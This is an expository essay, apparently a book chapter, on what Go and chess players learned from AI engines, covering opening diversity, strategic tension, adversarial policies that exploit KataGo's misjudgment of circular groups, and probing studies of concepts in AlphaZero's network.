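This concentration is compatible with the rise in novelty because the two studies measured different things. Shin and colleagues tracked the order of moves across the whole board, where a few popular corner patterns can combine in many new ways. A new pattern also adds to concentration once everyone plays it.

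The strongest players changed the most. By 2021, the ten most common patterns accounted for 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think top players are better at working out why an engine's move is good and how to follow it up. Their earlier study found larger gains in move quality among less skilled players, but those players had more room to improve, and adopting a pattern is not the same as playing it well.

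One would expect some loss of variety if people were learning. Backgammon players also became more alike when they stopped slotting with a 4-1, and they were right to stop. A joseki is supposed to be a corner pattern that is fair to both sides, and by the engine's estimates the new ones are fairer than the old. The worry is that professionals will also drop patterns that are nearly as good, which would gain them almost nothing in each game and leave fewer of them exploring positions where the engine might be wrong.

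Go players sometimes conformed in this way before they had engines. Beheim describes an eighth move that grew more popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the century, said the move was poor, and it disappeared from professional play shortly afterwards. A sudden change in what professionals play may therefore reflect only their trust in an authority's judgment.

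### Four centuries of openings

After losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes the remark as evidence of the limits of human creativity. If the remark were right, one would expect engines to have made the old openings obsolete.

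Beheim looked for such a break in 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, using the first two moves of each. These two moves set the character of much that follows. To measure variety he calculated

*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the share of games that begin with opening *i*. Two equally common openings give *D* = 2, but if one accounts for 90% of games and the other for 10%, *D* is only about 1.4. Over the whole period players used 256 different openings, but *D* was just 11.1, because eight of them made up 90% of the games.

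The variety of openings reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee, and then rose moderately when superhuman engines arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate of change has since returned to its earlier level. Beheim found much larger changes before computers influenced the game. In the early 1930s, young professionals, including Go Seigen, introduced many radical openings, most of which fell out of use after the Second World War. The engines did not produce a new family of openings on that scale.

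Engines that learned without any human games still start the game much as modern professionals do. Beheim takes this as a sign that centuries of human experimentation worked. Ke Jie's verdict seems too harsh, at least for the opening moves.

But the first two moves are a very coarse description of an opening. They show which points the players choose first, but an early 3-3 invasion comes later and doesn't change the count. This is probably why Beheim found only a brief disturbance, while Choi and colleagues found that the most popular corner patterns had been replaced within a few years. Beheim's diagrams of the first seven moves fit this explanation. The main families of openings survived, but one of the most popular had fewer common continuations after engines arrived.

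### Strategic tension

Cerioli and colleagues adapted a method first used for chess to try to measure strategic tension, their term for how much the different parts of the board depend on one another. Unlike openings and move quality, it is meant to describe how a whole game is played. A player can deal with each area separately when tension is low, but when it is high, one move may affect the safety of several groups at once.

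They used KataGo to estimate who would end up controlling each intersection. They then added a stone at a random empty point and noted how the estimates changed for every group of stones and every contested area. After repeating this with other random stones, they gave each pair a link of strength

*w*(*i*, *j*) = *e*^(−*d*/*L*) × |average of *ΔᵢΔⱼ*| × √(*EᵢEⱼ*)/19.

Here *Δᵢ* is the change in expected control of group or area *i*. The product is consistently large if the two are affected together, whether or not the same player benefits in both places. The first term weakens the link as the distance *d* between them grows, at a rate set by *L*. The *E* terms account for the liberties of groups and the size of contested areas. Contested areas have no direct links to each other.

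The tension of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these strengths. It grows when links become stronger and when more groups are linked together. For example, the tension is *w* if only two groups are linked, with strength *w*, and 3*w* if four groups are all linked to one another with that strength.

Tension in professional games rose between 1980 and 2026. The total for each four-year period, based on about 150 games, is the average tension at each move, added up over moves 1 to 200. A straight line fitted to these totals accounts for 64% of the variation between periods (*R*² = 0.643, *p* = 0.002). Professionals since 2016 have played with more tension than those of 2000 to 2015, and only slightly less than Leela Zero at its peak in the middlegame.

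Cerioli and colleagues attribute the change to learning from AI, but tension began to rise after 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. It had been fairly stable until 2007, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high since. The fitted line shows only that tension increased over the whole period and cannot show whether 2016 was a turning point.

They point out that Crazy Stone, an early program that used Monte Carlo tree search, appeared around 2006. Professionals are unlikely to have learned much from it, since Choi and colleagues put its Elo rating below 2,000, compared with about 3,800 for the best humans, and say that Go programs before AlphaGo played only at an amateur level. The internet is a more plausible cause of the early rise. It let professionals play and study one another's games across borders, and Beheim found that openings had been changing faster since it arrived.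 The sample may also have contributed, because it includes international tournaments that did not exist in 1980. AlphaGo and later engines could still have contributed to the peak after 2016.

Among amateurs, tension falls as players improve, and beginners' games are even more tense than random play because beginners crowd their stones together in constant local fights. Cerioli and colleagues argue from this that greater strength alone does not explain why professional play became more tense. They also compared the distance between successive moves and the number of stones captured. By these two measures, recent professionals are closer to the engines than earlier ones were, mostly because they capture more stones. In other habits, such as how often they play in contact with enemy stones, professionals have become less like the engines that play in computer tournaments.

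## When the model is wrong: a blind spot in Go programs

KataGo, one of the engines that researchers used to score professionals' moves, is far stronger than any person. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that beat KataGo in almost every game, even though novices could beat that program.

### Training an opponent for one program

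KataGo learned by self-play, as AlphaZero did. Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network and trained a new network, the adversary, on games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

The researchers also changed the tree search. An ordinary engine assumes its opponent would choose the same moves it would. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running KataGo on any position the search reached, but not access to its weights.

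A new adversary network would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn very little, so training started against an early, weak version of KataGo without search. The adversary moved to a harder opponent whenever it was winning often enough.

A Go game ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this by inducing KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on the board. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of them. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy with a rule against passing too early and trained a new adversary, which learned to capture large circular groups of stones. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

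### The circular trap

A surrounded group in Go can survive if it encloses two separate empty points, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. It can also escape by capturing some of the stones around it. The adversary's trap has four steps:

1. The adversary places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo builds around it.
2. KataGo's stones join up into a ring with the small group inside.
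3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The adversary fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures all of it.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary started the inner group at move 20 and began surrounding the ring at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, and the researchers thought that even a player with a few months' experience might have saved it. The simplest defence is to capture the small group inside the ring first. But KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered that estimate only one move before losing the ring.

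The table shows how often the adversary won against the strongest KataGo network of the time. A visit is one step of the tree search, so more visits mean KataGo looks at more continuations before it moves. Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is already superhuman at 128 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
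| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but even 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, are sometimes far too few. Wang and colleagues took five positions that KataGo had misplayed with 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% would put the adversary's rating about 620 points above KataGo's. But one of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and ended up with a novice's rating. Elo ratings assume that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones, which isn't true of the adversary.

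### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wang and colleagues report that David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects the network counts a group's liberties by passing information along its stones. This works for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round, so the network may count the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties could then look as safe as a group with twelve.

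To test whether the ring was the problem, the researchers changed one or two stones to break it while keeping the best move and the likely winner the same. KataGo's evaluation changed greatly. The network's activations for the two versions of a position also differed, with large differences in a few places in layer 26. Training KataGo on circular positions changed the activations in the same places. This suggests where to look for the error, but Wang and colleagues caution that the error may start in an earlier layer.

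Self-play may explain why training had not corrected the mistake. Large rings are rare, and a copy of KataGo that misjudges them is unlikely to try to capture one. Chess masters underestimated the queen-versus-rook ending for a similar reason, since they had learned it against opponents who also made mistakes.

### A person learns the trick

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the study, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. The Financial Times described Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. Wang and colleagues give the same score and identify the opponent as JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS.

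Pelrine also beat the program after giving it nine handicap stones, extra stones placed on the board at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would win almost every game against any opponent. Pelrine then beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

This is stronger evidence of learning than anything in the records of professional games. Pelrine used the idea in new games, without help, against programs that the adversary had never trained on. Pelrine could not have memorised the games, because the method has to be adapted to whatever the opponent plays.

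In practice, the adversary seems to have been necessary to find the exploit. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Wu wrote in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum discussion started by the user RobertJasiek, that a couple of years earlier he had noticed several engines misjudging circular groups. The Financial Times was therefore not quite right to call the flaw previously unknown. The new discovery was that a player could produce these groups on purpose and win with them consistently.

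### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08%, started from positions with circular groups. By May 2023, the original adversary had stopped winning against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still using a slightly different form of the circular trap.

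Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. One of these alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo network beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but not the one trained to attack it. These are the win rates of the adversaries that worked best against heavy search:

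| KataGo network | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 59% | 42% |

KataGo was still vulnerable in May 2024, after another five months of training on circular positions, including examples from the previous attack. It had learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. To a person the new traps look much like the old one, and Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could defend against them virtually every time. The higher figures for May 2024 do not mean that KataGo had become easier to beat, because the researchers trained a different adversary against each network.

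They also found a trap that doesn't involve a ring. Go has a rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but this rule forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. With this trap, the adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, though the trap worked much less often when KataGo searched more.

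The remaining repair was to change the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points at each layer, so Wu's explanation seemed to fit it especially well. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go engine based on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A new adversary still beat it with circular traps in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Convolution is therefore not the only cause, and the researchers consider self-play a likely one. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two designs, and Tseng and colleagues describe the result as more robust but still vulnerable.

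The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo has continued to train since then and now supports transformers, so the win rates may differ for current versions. But the earlier repairs also looked successful until someone trained a new adversary against them, so a current version would need to be tested against a newly trained adversary too.

### Facts about a model and facts about its domain

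Pelrine learned about a flaw in Go programs from studying a model, but not how to play better Go. People already knew how to tell whether a ring of stones was in danger. Pelrine learned that KataGo could not, which is useful only against programs with the same fault. A player who tried the method against a competent person would give up most of the board and then lose the inner group.

The result for two bishops against a knight, by contrast, would still be true if every chess program disappeared. A lesson is harder to classify when the only evidence for it is that an engine chooses a move. The choice might reflect something true about the game or an error in the network, and a player who copies the move cannot tell which.

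Checking with another engine helps only partly, because it may share the error. The original adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman engine, though it had never played either before. These rates are low, but a novice would normally have no chance. KataGo and Leela Zero, the two engines used to score the professionals' moves, therefore both had this blind spot. The same caution applies when researchers mark a chess grandmaster's answer as correct because it matches AlphaZero's.

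The rules of Go provide a check on KataGo's evaluation of the rings that does not depend on any engine. If KataGo rates a group as safe and the opponent then captures it by force, KataGo was wrong. The same check distinguishes the rings from move 37, another case where people and an engine disagreed. Actual play supported AlphaGo's unusual move but showed that KataGo had overrated the safety of its rings.

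### How much this affects ordinary play

Most of what players learn from engines probably doesn't involve circular groups. Wang and colleagues say that these positions are very rare in normal play, and Wu has estimated that dangerous large rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. The studies of professionals also scored only early moves, usually played before a ring could be surrounded, so the blind spot is no reason to doubt that professionals' openings improved.

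Engines also make serious mistakes in positions that people do reach. Wang and colleagues describe engines' trouble with the Flying Dagger, a very complicated joseki in which a player must find unusual moves to avoid falling behind. Wu improved KataGo's play by adding many variations of the joseki to the training games. Tseng and colleagues did not have those variations when they trained their transformer engine. The engine otherwise played at a strong professional level, but Ryan Li, a professional, played the Flying Dagger against it, gained a large early lead and won.

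Positions from this joseki seldom came up when KataGo played itself, but people do play them. For someone learning from an engine, how often similar positions appeared in its training matters more than how rare a position is in human games.

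## What chess players took from AlphaZero's games

By 2017, when Go professionals first had a superhuman engine to study, chess players had worked with one for about a decade. AlphaZero was also very strong, but unlike earlier chess engines, it had learned the game without human advice. DeepMind never released the program, so players had to learn from records of its games.

### A different kind of engine

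The best-known earlier engine, Stockfish, judged positions with a formula that people had designed. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the 2016 version. It scored a list of features *φᵢ*, such as material, king safety and pawn structure, multiplied each by a weight *wᵢ*, and added up the results:

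*v* = Σ *wᵢφᵢ*

Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second and chose the move that led to the best total score. A pawn added a roughly fixed value to that score, so to give one up, the engine had to find a way to win the material back or enough bonuses elsewhere to make up for the loss.

AlphaZero has no list of piece values. Training adjusts its value output *v* to make (*z* − *v*)² small, where *z* is the final result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). If positions with one pawn fewer but more active pieces kept leading to wins during self-play, the network learned to rate them highly. AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 positions per second, roughly one for every 900 of Stockfish's, and used its policy to choose which ones.

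In a 100-game match against Stockfish with a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them with White, and drew the rest. The Chessprogramming wiki mentions criticism of the playing conditions and a possible hardware advantage. A year later DeepMind reported another 1,000 games against several versions of Stockfish, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

By the Elo formula, these scores put AlphaZero about 100 points ahead in the first match and 50 in the second. Stockfish was already hundreds of points stronger than any person, so the extra strength made little difference to someone hoping to learn. Players were more interested in how AlphaZero won. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that the chess community saw a dynamic, unconventional style unlike that of any earlier engine. DeepMind was describing the reception of its own program, but grandmasters were just as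 enthusiastic. Peter Heine Nielsen, who coached the world champion Magnus Carlsen, compared AlphaZero to a superior species landing on Earth and showing people how it plays chess.

### The queen in the corner

Players noticed that AlphaZero tended to advance the pawn at the edge of the board towards the enemy king and to give up material for lasting activity. One of the ten games DeepMind published from the first match shows both habits.

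Playing White, AlphaZero gave up a pawn in the opening to develop its pieces quickly. It later pushed its rook's pawn to h4 on move 31, h5 on move 36 and h6 on move 42. (The letter is the column and the number is the row, counted from White's side.) On h6, the pawn was close to Black's king on g8 and controlled g7, a square Black's pieces needed.

On move 44, Stockfish's queen took a second pawn. AlphaZero attacked the queen with a rook, and it retreated to h8, in the corner beside its king. AlphaZero then gave up one rook for a knight and moved the other to f6. Stockfish's queen now had only two moves. If it went to g7, AlphaZero's h-pawn would capture it, and if it took the rook on f6, AlphaZero's queen would capture it.

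Players usually count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one. By that count Black was four points ahead, but the queen was doing almost nothing. Black moved rooks and pawns for a few turns, then gave up the queen for the rook on move 56. White won four moves later.

AlphaZero's pawn on h6 was a permanent nuisance to Stockfish, though it made no threat that Stockfish could not handle. Its value depended on what might happen around the king over the next fifteen moves. Players can use this idea more widely than Qc1, because the king castles to that side in most games and the pawn is nearly always available. AlphaZero used it in other games too, including another of the ten, in which it was two pawns down after 15 moves and pushed the h-pawn on move 18.

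### Sorting the games by hand

Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster and twice British champion, and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, made the most thorough attempt to turn these games into lessons. DeepMind gave them access to more than 2,000 unpublished games, and they published their book *Game Changer* in January 2019. They looked for recurring plans in the games, named them and gave each a chapter with annotated examples. The topics include the march of the rook's pawn, outposts (secure squares for a piece in enemy territory), piece activity, and sacrifices for "time, space and damage". Bilalić and colleagues note that the book also analyses targeted experiments with AlphaZero.

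Nunn had done something similar with endgame databases, but he could check a proposed rule against every position it covered, and Sadler and Regan had no table that let them do this. A chapter of instructive pawn marches shows how the plan succeeds, but it is much less useful for learning how often AlphaZero pushed the pawn and gained nothing, or held it back because pushing would have been a mistake. A player needs to know this too, since an advanced pawn can become a weakness and cannot move back.

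The chapter headings are also terms an experienced club player would recognise. The familiar terms made the book easy to learn from, but they fit Schut and colleagues' objection that people who read a machine's games find the patterns they already have concepts for.

### Carlsen's new style

Carlsen was the most prominent player to say that AlphaZero had changed his chess. In June 2019 he called the program his hero and said, "I have become a very different player in terms of style". According to Bilalić and colleagues, he came to clearly prefer activity over material and made sacrifices for long-term advantages, which most players avoid doing because the outcome is so uncertain. From July 2018 to October 2020 Carlsen played 125 games against elite opposition without a loss, winning 42 and drawing 83.

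AlphaZero may not explain Carlsen's streak. Bilalić and colleagues compared his moves with Stockfish's choices and found that his accuracy had peaked around 2012 and 2013, long before AlphaZero. His play in 2018 and 2019 was among his best but did not reach that level.

This is consistent with what Carlsen said. Accuracy measures how much a player loses by not choosing the engine's move. If an engine rates a quiet move and a pawn sacrifice as equally good, a player can switch from one to the other without affecting accuracy. The sacrifice may even lower accuracy later, because it leads to positions that are harder for both players. The figures give no sign that Carlsen's decisions improved, but they are a poor test of whether his style changed.

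### Why chess players gained less than Go players

Bilalić and colleagues looked for a wider improvement in 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021. For each year, they took the 20 highest-rated players overall, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65, along with their opponents. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level usually know by heart, and everything after move 60.

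The top 20 players improved from the mid-1990s to the early 2010s and then levelled off. Their play got considerably worse in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of the pandemic or faster time limits. It did not measurably improve after neural-network engines arrived. Players over 65 improved in the late 2010s, but they had started improving before the new engines came out, and the sample contains few of their moves from earlier years.

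Players under 20 improved suddenly around 1999, when home computers became strong enough to be useful opponents and the internet gave players access to recorded games. The record age for becoming a grandmaster also fell by almost three years between 1991 and 2002. Because stronger computers and online access to games arrived together, it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to engines.

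*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses a better comparison, between West German players, who could practise against chess computers in the 1980s, and Soviet players, who lacked similar access. According to Bilalić and colleagues' summary, the West Germans improved more, and computers helped only players who were weaker than the machines. As with the Go players in the South Korean army, access depended on politics rather than personal interest. But the two countries also differed in coaching and in how strong their players already were, so the comparison is not as clean as an experiment.

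The difference between chess and Go makes sense if people learn only from machines stronger than they are, because chess players already had such machines, while Go players had none until AlphaGo. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the new chess engines were less than 30 Elo points stronger than earlier programs, which were already about 700 points ahead of the best humans. The older engines had already identified most of the mistakes that a grandmaster could learn to avoid.

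The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta treat AlphaZero's arrival as a shock from outside chess in their paper *AlphaZero Ideas*, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reproduced in 2022. They claim the first causal evidence that an AI trained without human examples affected how people produce ideas. The timing supports their case because chess players had no say in when DeepMind published, and a sudden change in their habits would be hard to explain by a slow trend.

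A change in play in 2018 could plausibly come from AlphaZero's own games, but by 2020 players had several ways to learn the same ideas. Volunteers released Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, in 2018. DeepMind published about 200 more AlphaZero games that December, and the book *Game Changer* came out in January 2019. Stockfish added a neural network in 2020.

### Holding the tension

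If AlphaZero and its successors play in a different style, the difference should be measurable. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, developed the measure of tension later adapted for Go. In chess, tension exists when pieces could capture one another but the players leave them where they are.

The researchers draw a network for each position. They link a piece to any enemy piece it can capture, any friendly piece it defends (meaning it could recapture there), and any empty square where it could capture an arriving enemy. As in Go, the tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. It is higher when many pieces are linked to one another than when one piece has many separate links. For example, the tension is 2 if a queen is linked to four pieces that have no links among themselves, and 4 if all five pieces are linked to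 one another.

Tension reached a higher peak in 1,200 games between top human players than in 1,200 games between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. In the human games it peaked around move 20, when many players are still following memorised openings, and then fell quickly, while the engines sustained it for much longer. Humans captured on 20.2% of their moves and engines on 13.0%.

Part of this difference may come from the time limits and openings. The main human sample consists of rapid and blitz games, in which each player has at most about 25 minutes, while the engines typically had two hours each. Grandmasters kept more tension in games with long time limits, though still less than the engines. Engine tournaments have also often started games from openings that the organisers chose, which affects the positions that follow.

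More tension does not always mean better play. The researchers simulated 300 games of random legal moves, and these had more tension than either human or engine games, because random players leave pieces attacking each other by accident. Tension fell sharply when a program looked just one move ahead and captured whatever it could. Among people rated from 1,000 to 2,700 on an online site, the total tension over a game increased almost linearly with Elo (*R*² = 0.970 for rapid games and 0.975 for blitz). It also rose when Stockfish searched more deeply, but less regularly (*R*² = 0.497).

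Cerioli and colleagues think people simplify because they cannot keep track of so many possible captures. If so, "keep the tension" is poor advice for players who cannot calculate well enough. AlphaZero's queen move to a1, similarly, worked only because AlphaZero had checked every threat. But stronger players do hold the tension for longer, so humans can do this to some extent. The study compares people with engines, not people before and after AlphaZero, so it cannot show whether grandmasters have become more like engines in this respect.

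Chess engines owe their strength to more than speed. In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Nicholas Carlini (2026) adapted a modern version of Stockfish to run on an ordinary mid-1990s processor and estimated its rating at 3,300, give or take 87 points. Garry Kasparov was rated just under 2,800 when he lost to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that examined more than 200 million positions per second. The modern program can play this well on old hardware because it chooses better moves to examine and judges them better. People improve in these ways too, although even the old PC calculates far more than a person can, and much of the program's judgment is stored in numerical weights that nobody can read as advice.

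### Old ideas at new prices

Most of the ideas in AlphaZero's games were already familiar to grandmasters. Bent Larsen, a Danish grandmaster who was among the world's best in the 1960s, was famous for pushing his rook's pawns. Tigran Petrosian, world champion from 1963 to 1969, was famous for giving up a rook for a knight or bishop to get a lasting positional advantage. Kasparov wrote in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero's dynamic style was like his own. AlphaZero's openings also mostly confirmed what people knew. Silver and colleagues found that it discovered all twelve of the most common human openings during self-play, though *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* notes that it later played some of them less often, such as the French Defence.

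Chess computers' moves had also baffled experts before AlphaZero. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recalls that Kasparov accused IBM of cheating after Deep Blue played with unexpected subtlety in 1997. In 2006, commentators ridiculed a rook manoeuvre by the engine Deep Fritz against the world champion Vladimir Kramnik, but it provoked weaknesses near Kramnik's king, and Deep Fritz won.

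Players probably came to value these ideas more highly after AlphaZero. They had treated an early push of the h-pawn as an occasional weapon or a matter of personal taste. AlphaZero's results suggested that it was worth considering in many ordinary positions. Something similar happened with the split in backgammon and the early 3-3 invasion in Go.

A change in how players value an idea can matter a great deal, because experts often fail to use ideas they know. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* describes an experiment in which chess players saw positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Once they had thought of the familiar solution, they had trouble finding the better one, and their performance was about one standard deviation lower than a control group's. A player who automatically answers an attack with a quiet defensive move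 might never consider advancing the h-pawn.

Even when players know that an idea is generally good, they must still calculate whether it works in a given position. An analysis on Lichess, a free chess site, considers the same White sacrifice in two positions that differ only in whether Black's rook's pawn is on h6 or h7. White has the advantage with the pawn on h6, but Black is much better with it on h7. The analyst argues that grandmasters often see the right idea but reject it because they miss a critical move when calculating. In such cases, AlphaZero's advantage is its computing power, and a book of its ideas would help players only a little.

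### When everyone has the same engine

Since 2020, anyone with a home computer has been able to consult a neural-network engine stronger than any person. Players can look up a pawn sacrifice before the game, but so can their opponents. Widely studied recommendations win few games, so a player may prefer a line that the engine rates a little lower but the opponent has not prepared. Carlsen was doing this before AlphaZero, opening his 2016 world championship match against Sergey Karjakin with the Trompowsky Attack, which gives White little advantage by an engine's standards but avoids the most heavily analysed positions.

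Cerioli and colleagues looked at games in which one side was ahead by at least one pawn, by Stockfish's estimate, after 20 moves. That side went on to win about 71% of human games but only about 59% of engine games. An engine can defend difficult positions that a person would lose. A line that is safe with perfect defence may therefore be a bad choice for a human defender, and one that an engine rates as harmless may be a good way to play for a win.

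In *Cognitive Ecstasy*, Jennifer Shahade (2026), a former US women's champion, warns of the delusion that immediate access to the right answers makes a player better. She recommends that players who meet an idea beyond their own ability work backwards from the engine's move until it makes sense. Judit Polgar, the strongest woman in chess history, and Ernő Rubik, the inventor of the Rubik's Cube, argue in *How can humans prosper in the AI era?* (2026) that faster answers threaten the experience of experimenting, failing and discovering things for oneself. Shahade's method keeps some of that experience, since the player still has to find the reason for the engine's move.

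## Finding familiar chess ideas inside AlphaZero

Researchers with access to AlphaZero's network could examine its activations as well as its games, but it was not obvious that the activations would contain anything a chess player would recognise. Researchers had found human concepts in networks trained on human data, such as labelled photographs, but AlphaZero had learned without human data. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, carried out the first systematic search for human concepts in its network in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*.

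### How a probe works

A probe is a simple formula that predicts a known concept from a network's activations. To build probes, the researchers first wrote each concept as a function that turns a position into a number. The function for having both bishops, for example, returns 1 if the player to move has them and 0 otherwise. The function for king safety returns a score based on the pawns sheltering the king and the pieces attacking the squares around it. Many of the functions came from Stockfish 8's formula for judging positions, and the researchers added 116 of their own.

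They then took positions from 100,000 human games, using up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and others to test it. For each position they computed the concept's value, *c*, and ran the position through AlphaZero's network to get **z**, the 16,384 activations of one layer. The probe's prediction is

*g*(**z**) = **w** · **z** + *b*

where **w** contains one weight for each activation and *b* is a constant. (For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the result into a probability.) Training the probe means choosing **w** and *b* to minimise

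average of (*g*(**z**) − *c*)² + *λ* Σ|*wᵢ*|.

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second pushes most of the probe's weights to zero, so it uses only a small fraction of the activations. AlphaZero's own weights stay fixed.

The score for a numerical concept is *r*², which is 1 if the probe predicts every test position perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. For a yes-or-no concept, the score is 2 × accuracy − 1, so a probe that gets 90% of the test positions right scores 0.8. The answer is yes for half the test positions, so random guessing scores about 0.

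A probe can score highly even if AlphaZero has not learned the concept, because the position on the board determines the value of every concept, and a probe can compute some of these values, such as the number of pieces, directly from the input. The researchers also trained probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights. If a concept is easier to read from the trained network than from either of these, training must have made the difference. They repeated the procedure for all 20 layers and for copies of the network saved at many points during a million training steps.

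### What the probes could read

Probes could read many concepts from the network, including some complicated ones. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the longer preprint, reports that probes halfway through the network predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with an *r*² above 0.75. Probes also accurately detected whether a player could capture the enemy queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. A checkmate threat depends on a move that has not been played yet, so the network probably looks ahead at least a little.

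Concepts about pawns accounted for a disproportionate share of the failures. One example is the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's only bishop. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the method may be at fault, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a probe limited to a few activations may not capture them all.

Stockfish's score for material became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers after about 100,000 training steps, even as AlphaZero got stronger. Sadler and Regan had concluded from AlphaZero's games that it weighs material differently from Stockfish, and the probes support this. But the later layers might still store the same information in a form that a linear formula cannot read.

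The probes' largest errors also had a pattern. In 12 test positions, the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation gave a score far too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation formula can ignore such captures because the program's search always continues to the end of an exchange. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network must account for the capture. The errors therefore revealed a difference in how the two programs divide work between search and evaluation, not a new idea about chess.

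### The order in which AlphaZero learned

Most of these concepts were hard to read until about 32,000 training steps, and then their scores rose quickly. To find out which concepts mattered to AlphaZero's evaluation, McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict its value output from the concepts:

*v̂* = tanh(**w** · **c** + *b*)

Here **c** is a list of concept values, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, the range of the value output. When the list contained only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the weights settled close to the usual piece values. With a broader list, material became important early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility became important mainly after 32,000 steps.

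Kramnik reached similar conclusions from the games. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between copies of AlphaZero saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. The first copy evaluated material poorly and lost all 100 of its games against the second. The third handled king safety better than the second, and the fourth was better than the third at assessing which attacks would work. This agreement is useful evidence because Kramnik examined the moves rather than the network's activations.

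Kramnik thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, meaning short forcing sequences, before the slower skill of positional play. The researchers tested this by having copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training play 1,000 games from ten sharp openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones. From 32,000 to 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. From 64,000 to 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. The differences are small, though in the direction Kramnik expected. Quiet openings also produce more draws, which can make the stronger player's lead look smaller.

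### Openings in AlphaZero and in human history

AlphaZero's opening play changed at about the same time as its concepts did. Its policy gave four common replies to White's king's pawn opening (1. e4) a combined probability of 20% at the start of training and 80% by about 60,000 steps.

Human players' choices for White's first move grew more varied over the centuries, while AlphaZero's narrowed during training. The table converts McGrath and colleagues' figures for these moves into the equivalent number of equally common moves, the measure of variety that Beheim used for Go openings.

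| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 1.3 (1400–1800) | 3.7 (end of the 20th century) |
| AlphaZero | 20 (untrained) | 7 (after a million steps) |

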